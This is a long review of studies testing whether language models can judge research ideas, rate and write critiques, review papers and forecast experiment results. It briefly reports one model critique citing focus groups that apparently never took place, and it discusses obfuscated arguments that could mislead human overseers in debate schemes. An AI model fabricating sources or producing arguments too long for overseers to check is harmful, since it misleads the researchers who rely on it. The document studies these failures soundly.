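In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 NLP researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and all the ideas were rewritten in a uniform style. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas.

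To measure how much the reviewers agreed, the authors used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked those picks against the other half. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference agreed 71.9% of the time, but they could see experimental results. The best model judge matched the human reviews 53.3% of the time.

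That judge had done far better in an earlier check. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* gave it pairs of papers, one accepted and one rejected, both rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. This success with finished papers did not carry over to ideas that nobody had tried, perhaps because the rewritten proposals still contained hints about what worked, or because the model had seen some of the papers in training.

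The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10). In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether these scores predicted how well the ideas worked out in practice. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. Another 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing whose idea each had been.

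| Average score out of 10 | Idea only | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, model ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, model ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be chance, but the larger fall in their scores is much less likely to be. Si and colleagues found that individual ideas' scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting before the work even tended to be rated less exciting after it.

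The comments help explain why. People reading a bare idea often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that the project would be exciting if it did. Reviewers of finished projects saw that it hadn't worked, or noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had raised earlier. A few of the model's ideas also called for studies with human participants that were too expensive to run, but leaving these out did not change the result.

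The weak correlation somewhat overstates the problem. Both sets of scores are noisy, which would weaken the correlation even if good ideas reliably became good projects. The second set is also still opinion, though better informed, and all the ideas were about prompting. Still, the result suggests that expert approval of an untried idea doesn't reliably predict what the research will produce. A model could match every answer in TASTE and still recommend disappointing projects, and some of the answers marked wrong may reflect the researchers' mistakes. The link between novelty and the researchers' preferences also looks less reassuring, since the novelty scores of the model-written NLP ideas fell by about a point after people carried them out.

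Researchers can test a model's judgment against what other scientists went on to use, instead of relying on opinions of untried ideas. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. The papers all proposed ways of training models to do better at mathematics, coding and reasoning, so the benchmark tested taste in AI research generally. Each model read pairs of short summaries with the results removed and recommended one project from each pair. *TastyBench* then compared the ranking these choices produced with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told explicitly that citations were the only goal.

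A famous author or a large computing budget can also attract citations. Papers that reached publication had mostly succeeded, so *TastyBench* is a poor test of whether a model can spot ideas that will fail. It also has no human scores for comparison, and experts might do just as badly.

Models have had the same trouble outside AI research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on pitches for management research and found them barely better than chance. Models did much better after further training on which papers journals had published, so the skill may be partly trainable where there is a long record of decisions. Alignment has a much shorter record, and a model trained this way learns what editors accept, which may not be what is true or useful.

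A small trial by Baig and colleagues shows how unpredictable human selection can be. In December 2025 they entered two model-written proposals in the real selection meeting for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the committee. One author had shortlisted three of 40 model-generated proposals, and the other two authors picked the final two. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to show how well models write, but unless all 40 were poor, Baig and colleagues had quite different taste from the committee.

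### What a weak second opinion is worth

Even an adviser who is right only 60% of the time provides some information. Suppose a researcher choosing between two plans picks the better one 70% of the time. She consults a model that does so 60% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of hers. Both rates are invented, and TASTE does not measure how often a choice is correct. Over 100 such decisions, both would be right in 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42 cases and both wrong in 12. Only the researcher would be right in 28, and only the model in 18.

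They agree in 54 cases, and she is right in 42 of those, so agreement should raise her confidence from 70% to about 78%. They disagree in the other 46, and she is right in 28 of those, so disagreement should lower it to about 61%.

But she is still right 61% of the time when the model disagrees, so she should keep her own choice. She will then be right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as without the model. The model helps only by showing her which choices to recheck. If she rechecked the 46 disagreements and caught a third of her 18 mistakes, without changing any correct choices, she would be right in 76 cases. She would still miss the 12 cases in which both were wrong, because the model's agreement had made her more confident about them.

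If the researcher and the model tend to make the same mistakes, agreement means less. The table keeps their accuracies at 70% and 60% and changes only how often both are wrong at once:

| Both wrong, out of 100 | Her chance of being right if they agree | Her chance of being right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (independent) | 78% | 61% |
| 21 | 71% | 68% |
| 30 (the model shares all her mistakes) | 67% | 100% |

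In the middle row, the model's opinion is almost useless. In the bottom row, its agreement should make her slightly less confident, because it agrees with her every time she is wrong.

Errors could overlap like this if the model had learned from the same papers as the researcher, or if she had let slip which plan she preferred. TASTE provides only weak evidence about how far models share researchers' views. Fable 5 matched the official answer on 64% of the 63 pairs where most outside scores supported that answer, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most opposed it. A model that closely followed the outside scorers would have scored well below 50% on those 16. Fable 5 therefore doesn't seem to be copying a view shared by the whole group, though 16 pairs are too few to be sure.

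Training could change this. Baig and colleagues expect TASTE's most immediate use to be checking whether new training methods improve models' judgment. A developer who chose methods by their TASTE scores would select for agreement with researchers, including with their mistakes. The resulting model might be right more often but less useful as a second opinion, because it would be less likely to object when the researcher was wrong.

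## How good are the objections and reviews that models write?

A model that can't tell which of two research plans is better may still notice something wrong with one of them. Choosing requires judging both plans as a whole, whereas an objection only has to be right about one thing, and the researcher can check it before she acts on it. But writing a critique and rating one are separate skills. A model that writes twenty objections, two of them excellent, is useful, but if it can't tell which two, the researcher still has to read all twenty.

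### How to score an argument

Researchers have measured how well models rate objections more carefully than how well they write them. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques by hand, and five other people rated some. The dataset, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), covers questions that no experiment can settle, in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Its premise is that people who will never agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good, especially if they can see which objections the text has already answered.

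Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- *centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- *strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims
- *correctness*: how much of what the critique states is true
- *clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means
- *dead weight*: how much of it has no bearing on the argument
- *single issue*: whether it sticks to one point
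- *overall*: how good it is, all things considered

Under the scoring rules, a critique made up of true but trivial remarks gets full marks for correctness but a very low overall score. A critique with one sound argument and nine bad ones loses marks for correctness, but it gets as much credit for refuting the position as if it had made only the sound argument.

Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength when they compare raters or models, because it is often unclear which of the two is low. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some criterion, but the criterion doesn't matter much. One rater takes the target to be approval voting as a whole, which is central, and finds the attack weak, so she gives 1.0 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another takes the target to be the narrow claim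 that approval voting meets the criterion. He thinks the critic has refuted that claim but it is unimportant, so he gives 0.1 for centrality and 1.0 for strength. Both products are 0.1, so someone who fully accepted the position should lose about a tenth of her confidence in it.

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This plausible objection fails because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept it. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that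 the second premise is already a claim about what people ought to do, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true. The experts gave that critique 0.95 or more overall.

All three experts gave the failed critique full marks for centrality and clarity and found no dead weight in it, so a hurried reader would have noticed nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues think Opus 4 made a fairly typical mistake by reaching a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing models examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

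The human raters disagreed too, but they could usually resolve their differences. Between four and six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements, which were mostly about what a text meant. Only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5, the best model judge in 2025, still did noticeably worse than the people. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a combined measure, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

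Before that discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings with the best models' verdicts available. Her average distance from the group's eventual view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The authors' impression was that most of this improvement came from rechecking and that the models' verdicts added relatively little.

### The critiques that models wrote

About half of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version came from models, and these were disproportionately weak. They aren't a fair sample of what a model would write for a researcher, though. To get some of them, Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and kept ones that the judges disagreed on or rated highly, sometimes wrongly. They then picked from these by hand for variety and interest. Selecting for hard-to-judge critiques may well yield more bad critiques that seem plausible than a researcher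 would normally see. The raters weren't shown who had written each critique, but it was often obvious, and that may have affected their scores.

They also noticed that models occasionally made a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then showed that they hadn't understood it. This makes it hard for a rater to decide how much credit to give. It matters less to a researcher who recognizes the good objection and can finish the argument herself, but a beginner may accept the model's confused explanation along with the point.

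By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an overall score, 60% of which now comes from this dataset. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Zero corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

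Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would reach only about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on both of the other parts, the ceiling for the whole index is

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Top scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

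None of the three parts measures how well models write arguments, though Cooper and colleagues do have a method for this. They ask one model for a new critique of a position, then have a second model rate it after seeing the existing critiques and their human scores. They say the ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add this measure later. Until they do, we can infer little from 73.6 about how good Opus 5's own objections are.

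### Good with arguments, poor with proposals

In the previous section's test of research proposals, TASTE, the same Opus 5 agreed with researchers only 51% of the time. The two scores are on different scales, but a rough conversion is possible. Even if Opus 5 got 100 on the other two parts of the index, it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of $\rho$ would put a random pair of critiques in the right order with probability

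$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.56$ that is about 69%. Real ratings don't follow bell curves, and random pairs include easy ones, but the gap between 69% and 51% is too wide for the scales to explain.

One reason is probably that a judge of arguments has most of what it needs on the page. Anyone can settle the Aunt Dahlia case by thinking hard about two premises. Judging whether a probe project is worth doing, however, requires knowing about papers the proposal doesn't mention and predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run. The LMCA rules even let raters go with their uninformed guess when an empirical claim is hard to check, so raters can skip much of what makes proposals difficult to judge.

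The proposals were also closer to each other in quality than LMCA's critiques were. An earlier Claude model had already filtered out the proposals it rated poor, while LMCA contains many bad critiques, with an average overall score of a bit over 0.3. Researchers also agreed less about the proposals, so there was less of a pattern for any model to match.

Models may do well on LMCA partly by recognising style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, and that a judge could score well in "meaningless ways" by noticing such differences. It's hard to say how much of Opus 5's lead comes from this. To find out, experts could rate critiques of research proposals under the LMCA rules and test Opus 5 on them to see whether it still does well.

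If the first explanation is the main one, a researcher should trust a model more when it objects to her reasoning ("High accuracy in Polish wouldn't show that the probe detects truth") than when it objects to her choice of problem ("This isn't worth three months"). The first objection is about whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, while the second is a forecast.

### What one organisation got from it

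GiveWell, which directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health programmes, has published an unusually detailed account of using models to critique its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) covers six areas of GiveWell's grantmaking. Red teaming means looking for ways one's own work could be wrong.

In the first stage, a model with web search wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature on a programme. In the second, a model received that summary, GiveWell's report and some internal documents. It was instructed to list 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already addressed each one, estimate how much each would matter, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers then read the critiques and decided which were worth pursuing.

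| Programme | Critiques worth pursuing | Of these, new to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 1 |

That makes 17, six of them new. The researchers already had the other 11 concerns, but these weren't in the documents they gave the model. GiveWell learned nothing new from those 11, but they are decent evidence that the better objections resemble experts' objections. A newcomer to the subject might not have thought of any of them.

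One of the six new critiques concerned children with acute malnutrition. Programmes weigh children at admission and again at discharge. A child's weight goes up and down, so some of those admitted at a low point would have gained weight without treatment. This is regression to the mean, a standard objection that any statistics course covers but experts can still miss. GiveWell agreed that it had probably inflated its estimates.

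About 85% of the critiques either seemed unlikely to change the researchers' conclusions or misunderstood the work. Some objected to data that GiveWell doesn't use. Others included precise but baseless estimates, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness. One argued that free chlorine dispensers might make officials less keen to invest in piped water. GiveWell found this plausible, but the critique cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. A researcher might have dismissed this reasonable concern after checking the citation, or repeated the citation without checking it.

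GiveWell reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the model did not help sort good critiques from bad, even though its instructions told it to. Someone else tried to improve on the method by adding several checking stages. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) reports that about 90% of critiques passed these checks, though its author admits the checks may have been too lenient.

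People therefore did the filtering. Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, including an hour reading the output. Over six areas, staff spent roughly 26 minutes for each critique worth pursuing, or 75 minutes for each new one. A commenter asked whether the researchers would have done better to spend that time on the literature. GiveWell hadn't compared the two rigorously, but its impression was that the model was worth using on subjects GiveWell had studied less, such as syphilis, and not on bed nets or vaccines.

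The method worked less well on bed nets and malaria vaccines, for different reasons. GiveWell had already read most of the research on bed nets, so there was little left to find. Malaria vaccines are fairly new and have less published research. The table doesn't show these differences clearly, since bed nets yielded as many critiques worth pursuing as syphilis did, so the claim rests largely on the researchers' impressions. In a reply to a comment, GiveWell accepted that the method might amount to search and comparison, with little original criticism, but said this was enough to produce a few good leads per programme.

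In alignment, how much literature a model can search depends on the subject. Someone new to truth probes is in the position GiveWell was in with syphilis, because the papers exist and she hasn't read them. A model has much less to search when someone is trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to be honest.

The share of useful critiques may have risen since. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that around 30% were useful. It counted a critique as useful if it was worth looking into, even if it hadn't been shown to be right. GiveWell didn't expect the exercise to change its major grant decisions.

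### What people do with comments on a draft

Most of the evidence about feedback on drafts comes from academic peer review, where thousands of papers already have human comments for comparison. The studies differ in whether they measured what readers thought of the feedback, what readers changed in response, or whether the research improved.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recounts an early and influential comparison by Liang and colleagues in 2023. They had GPT-4 comment on full manuscripts and compared its comments with human reviews of 3,096 papers in Nature-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They also sent GPT-4's comments to 308 researchers, of whom 57.4% found the feedback helpful and 82.4% thought it more useful than the comments of at least some human reviewers. The second figure is a low bar, since some human reviewers are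 careless. Resembling human comments isn't proof of quality either, because a model that complains that a paper needs more experiments will resemble many human reviewers. The survey measured only how much researchers liked the feedback, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, repeated the exercise with a much better system and real submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, generated one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to test its mathematics, searched for related work, and criticised its own review before finalising it. Authors and committee members could rate individual human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

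AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest advantages were in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that readers hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues (by 0.38) and contained more technical errors (by 0.22). In LMCA's terms, the AI reviews found more but were weaker on centrality and correctness. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports a related fault, and its authors hope reviewers will weigh criticism of appendices with that bias in mind.

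These are also opinions, from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews were written by AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Only 13.8% of committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't.

In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a system that evaluates research ideas before anyone has carried them out, which is closer to sparring. The system splits an idea into its proposed methods and searches for papers where similar methods worked or failed. It separately compares the idea with earlier work to see what would be new. They tested it on 117 ideas from papers in four sciences, using 1,076 points that expert reviewers had made about those ideas. ScholarEval covered over 20% more of these points, in relative terms, than an OpenAI research agent that could also search the web. In a study with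 18 experts, it also did better on usefulness and on help with refining ideas.

Coverage measures overlap with reviewers' comments, so a system can raise its score by making more comments. Moussa and colleagues also kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, which leaves out the disputed ideas for which researchers would most want a second opinion. ScholarEval has shown that its comments match expert comments and that experts like them, but nobody has yet carried out the refined ideas alongside the original ones to see which worked better.

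Two large randomised experiments measured what people changed after receiving feedback from a model. In the one at ICLR 2025, the feedback went to the reviewers, not to the authors. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) built a system that read a submitted review and suggested how to make vague remarks more specific, or pointed to a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

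Two AI researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But these 100 came from reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions, and revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Thakkar and colleagues note that earlier work found that people who judge reviews are easily swayed by length. The conference's summary, Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, reports the 89% but not how the 100 reviews were chosen. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers where the system had commented on a review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

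In the other experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues took 31,020 papers recently posted online. For half of the papers, they emailed the authors a link to comments from a language model. Over the next month, this group posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group, which got no email. The baseline was very low, so this amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors probably never opened the link, which would dilute the effect. But any email about a paper might remind its author to upload a corrected version, so some of the extra revisions may not be due to the comments. Wang and colleagues found signs that the extra changes were more than cosmetic, but they call that analysis exploratory.

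So the ICLR experiment measured revision of reviews and the other measured revision of papers. Neither tested whether the research had improved.

In 2026, ICML, another machine learning conference, randomly assigned some of its reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule that let them use models to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference in paper scores or decisions, though reviews under the looser rule were 5.5–7% longer. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than they would have if everyone had followed the rules. ICML also offered authors AI feedback before the submission deadline, on about 4,500 papers, but evaluated it with a survey, which again measured only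 opinions. NeurIPS has designed an experiment in which reviewers work with a model and receive different amounts of guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

Planting a known flaw in a paper and checking who finds it comes closer to measuring whether criticism is right. Biswas and colleagues did this with published papers and found that their staged system caught considerably more of the planted flaws than a single simple prompt did. Human reviewers can do poorly at this task. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. A researcher whose colleagues skim her drafts may therefore benefit a good deal from even a mediocre model. But these tests don't show how many wrong objections she would have to read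 unless they also count false alarms.

### Can a novice tell a sound objection from a plausible one?

Those wrong objections do harm only if she fails to recognise them. The optimistic view is that evaluation is easier than generation. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes seconds. Similarly, the junior researcher with the truth probe may see at once why negated sentences matter when a model mentions them, because she only has to examine one part of the plan instead of searching all of it.

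Some proposals for supervising AI systems depend on this. In debate, two models argue opposite sides to help a person reach a better decision than she would alone, and Cooper and colleagues see their dataset as a contribution to that work. Their narrower claim is that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and it is supported by the fact that their raters settled most disputes. But those raters were specialists who spent 5 to 15 minutes on even a short critique, and some spent hours in discussion afterwards.

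An objection can also be harder to check than arithmetic. Multiplying 89 by 97 settles the question completely, but to check the objection about negated sentences, the researcher has to find and understand the relevant paper or train a probe. That may take her longer than it took the model to write ten more objections. Even when everything she needs is on the page, a wrong objection can be convincing, as Opus 4's rating of the Aunt Dahlia critique shows.

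Long arguments are even harder to check. Researchers working on debate have described *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a mistake but have so many steps that nobody can locate it in the time available. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. A model can produce such an argument without intending to mislead or flatter the reader, so even a harsh review can contain one.

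There doesn't seem to be a published test that gives new alignment researchers a mix of sound and unsound objections and counts how many they sort correctly. Some arithmetic shows why such a test would matter. Suppose a model writes 20 objections and 15% of them are sound, which was GiveWell's early figure for useful critiques. Suppose also, using invented rates, that an expert accepts 90% of the sound objections and 5% of the unsound ones, while a novice accepts 80% and 30%.

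| Sound objections, out of 20 | Share of accepted objections that are sound: expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 32% |
| 6 | 89% | 53% |

The novice recognises good objections nearly as well as the expert does, but she also accepts many bad ones. When most objections are bad, most of the ones she accepts are bad too. GiveWell thought the share of sound objections had roughly doubled by the end of 2025. Doubling that share helps the novice more than the expert, but she still acts on nearly as many bad objections as good ones.

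It is hard to say who should use models as critics. GiveWell found them most useful on subjects its staff had studied least, but also concluded that people familiar with its methods had to review the output. Its researchers could review output on unfamiliar subjects because someone new to syphilis can still know how to read a medical trial. A first-year alignment researcher may be new to both the subject and judging evidence.

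The experiment with emailed feedback has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues found clear effects only among less established authors. Those early in their careers made 18.9% more revisions. The researchers believe these authors gained most because they get the least criticism elsewhere. But perhaps senior authors read the same kind of comments and rightly ignored them. Counting revisions can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to read the revised papers and judge whether each change was an improvement.

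## Can a model predict how an experiment will turn out?

A junior researcher who can't tell whether an objection is sound can sometimes turn it into a prediction. If a model's objection is that her truth probe will fail on negated sentences in Polish, she can ask the model to predict the probe's accuracy on those sentences, write down her own prediction, and run the experiment. She can then score both predictions against the result, which is a clearer standard than the expert opinions TASTE relied on. An experiment can also mislead, through noise or a badly chosen measure, but its result doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the idea.

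Recent models predict an experiment's outcome fairly well when the outcome is a benchmark score and they can see the results of similar experiments. There is much less evidence that they predict well in unfamiliar fields, or on alignment questions that no benchmark settles.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the right answer. After several rounds of checking by hand, they had 1,585 pairs for testing. Each pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

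Without extra training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9%, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did about the same or slightly better. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and it got 77% with the same search tool.

For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority choice was right 48.9% of the time. The trained system scored 64.4%, getting 29 pairs right to the researchers' 22. Some of that lead could be luck, because about 95% of people guessing at random on 45 pairs would score between 35% and 65%. The system's 77% on the full set is much more reliable. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but the team picked those researchers based on their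 answers to the same pairs.

The researchers barely agreed with each other. On average, each sided with the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, which sounds respectable until one remembers that their own vote counts towards the majority. Suppose all five toss coins. The other four split evenly in 6 cases out of 16, and then the fifth person's vote decides the majority. In the other 10 cases the majority is already settled, and the fifth person matches it half the time:

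$$\frac{6}{16} + \frac{10}{16} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$$

People guessing at random would agree with their group's majority 69% of the time. A newcomer who asks one experienced colleague which of two methods will score higher may get little more than a guess, at least for pairs as close as these.

The models' 51.9% is harder to interpret because of how answers were scored. To deal with position bias, Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and marked the answer wrong if the model switched its choice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same scoring and puts random guessing at 25%, since a guesser has to be right twice. A model with no predictive ability would get about 50% if it never switched. But a model could also reach 52% by giving a consistent answer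 on 70% of pairs and being right on 74% of those. A researcher could get useful advice from the second model by asking in both orders and ignoring it whenever its answer changed. The score alone doesn't show which kind of model GPT-4.1 was.

Papers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a model might also do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues tested this and found that the trained system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. It also remained accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas. However, it was somewhat biased towards longer and more complicated ideas.

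The most demanding test used unpublished projects. Wen and colleagues took prompting ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out, and had their trained system predict whether each idea had beaten its baseline. It was right in 21 of the 33 cases (63.6%). This is encouraging because the answers can't have been in any training data, but 33 cases are very few. The result also means less if most of the ideas failed, because always predicting failure could then have scored well too.

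### When the better predictor can't explain itself

The 77% system is less useful for learning because it gives an answer without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, accuracy fell to 48%. They describe the finished system as a black box that does little to help people and AI work together beyond ranking ideas.

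Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to give reasons. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. The version that only named a winner scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Versions that wrote out reasons before choosing scored 71.4%. One of these kept writing coherent arguments, while another drifted into shallow ones, such as claiming that an idea was better because it was more recent when the descriptions contained no dates.

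The version with the shallow arguments did at least as well on new material. On pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, it scored 67.5%, compared with 61.8% for the version with coherent arguments. So a researcher can't judge a model's forecast by how sensible its explanation sounds, or assume that a correct forecast came with a correct explanation.

Much of the benefit of training disappeared outside the original field. Mule and colleagues also collected 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On these pairs, the version of the small model that only named a winner scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both scores are well above 25%, but the small model was no longer ahead. The first test was easier in one respect, because its ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas.

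Both papers tested general-purpose models that are now more than a year old. GPT-5's score of 61.1% already suggests that such models have some ability to predict which ideas work, because even a guesser who never switched would have almost no chance of reaching that score over 869 pairs.

### Past results help more than a better model

Most researchers can't train their own forecaster, but they can show an ordinary assistant their earlier results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine set-ups, including training small language models from scratch, teaching a model mathematics, and making a model run faster. Each record describes a starting point, a change to it, and how much the change helped or hurt. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100s, a common type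 of AI chip.

Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it hadn't seen, and its ranking of the changes was compared with the true ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without any records, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five set-ups. With records from the same set-up, it averaged 0.77. A simple regression that used the same records averaged about 0.60, so Opus 5 contributed something beyond what the regression extracted from them.

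In one of these set-ups, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models and found that the lowest-scoring model with records (Mistral Large 3, at 0.64) narrowly beat the highest-scoring model without them (Opus 5, at 0.62). Making Opus 5 think longer helped much less than giving it records. Its score rose from 0.61 at the lowest effort to 0.65 at the highest, whereas adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

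This should help researchers who keep a careful log of their experiments, including the failed ones. The model saw 320 earlier results in that set-up, and few junior researchers will have that many for one project. But in another set-up, which used reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

Records from other set-ups helped too, though less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five ways of training small models from scratch. Wang and colleagues haven't shown such transfer between more distant kinds of research. In one of their examples, records from other set-ups misled a simple method that looked up similar past changes. Switching to an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's weights) called Muon had mostly improved results in several set-ups, so the method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve another.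 That set-up already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted this almost exactly without any records. A researcher can make the same mistake as the look-up method when she applies a lesson from her last project to a new one.

### Choosing the next experiment

Experimental design involves predicting results, choosing what to try next, and deciding what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures these skills together while trying to exclude coding ability. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results, but it may not write or run experimental code. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is a model or a person.

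The eight tasks are secret, but *TasteVal* includes an unused task as an example. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion tokens in nine languages. A small model trained on the chosen text should then predict text well in all nine. The pool contains plenty of German but very little Basque or Zulu. A sensible first experiment uses an equal amount of text from each language, repeating text where a language has too little, as a baseline for later choices. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100.

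Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts could not use AI help to design or interpret experiments. The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs}}{\text{hours the model needs}}$$

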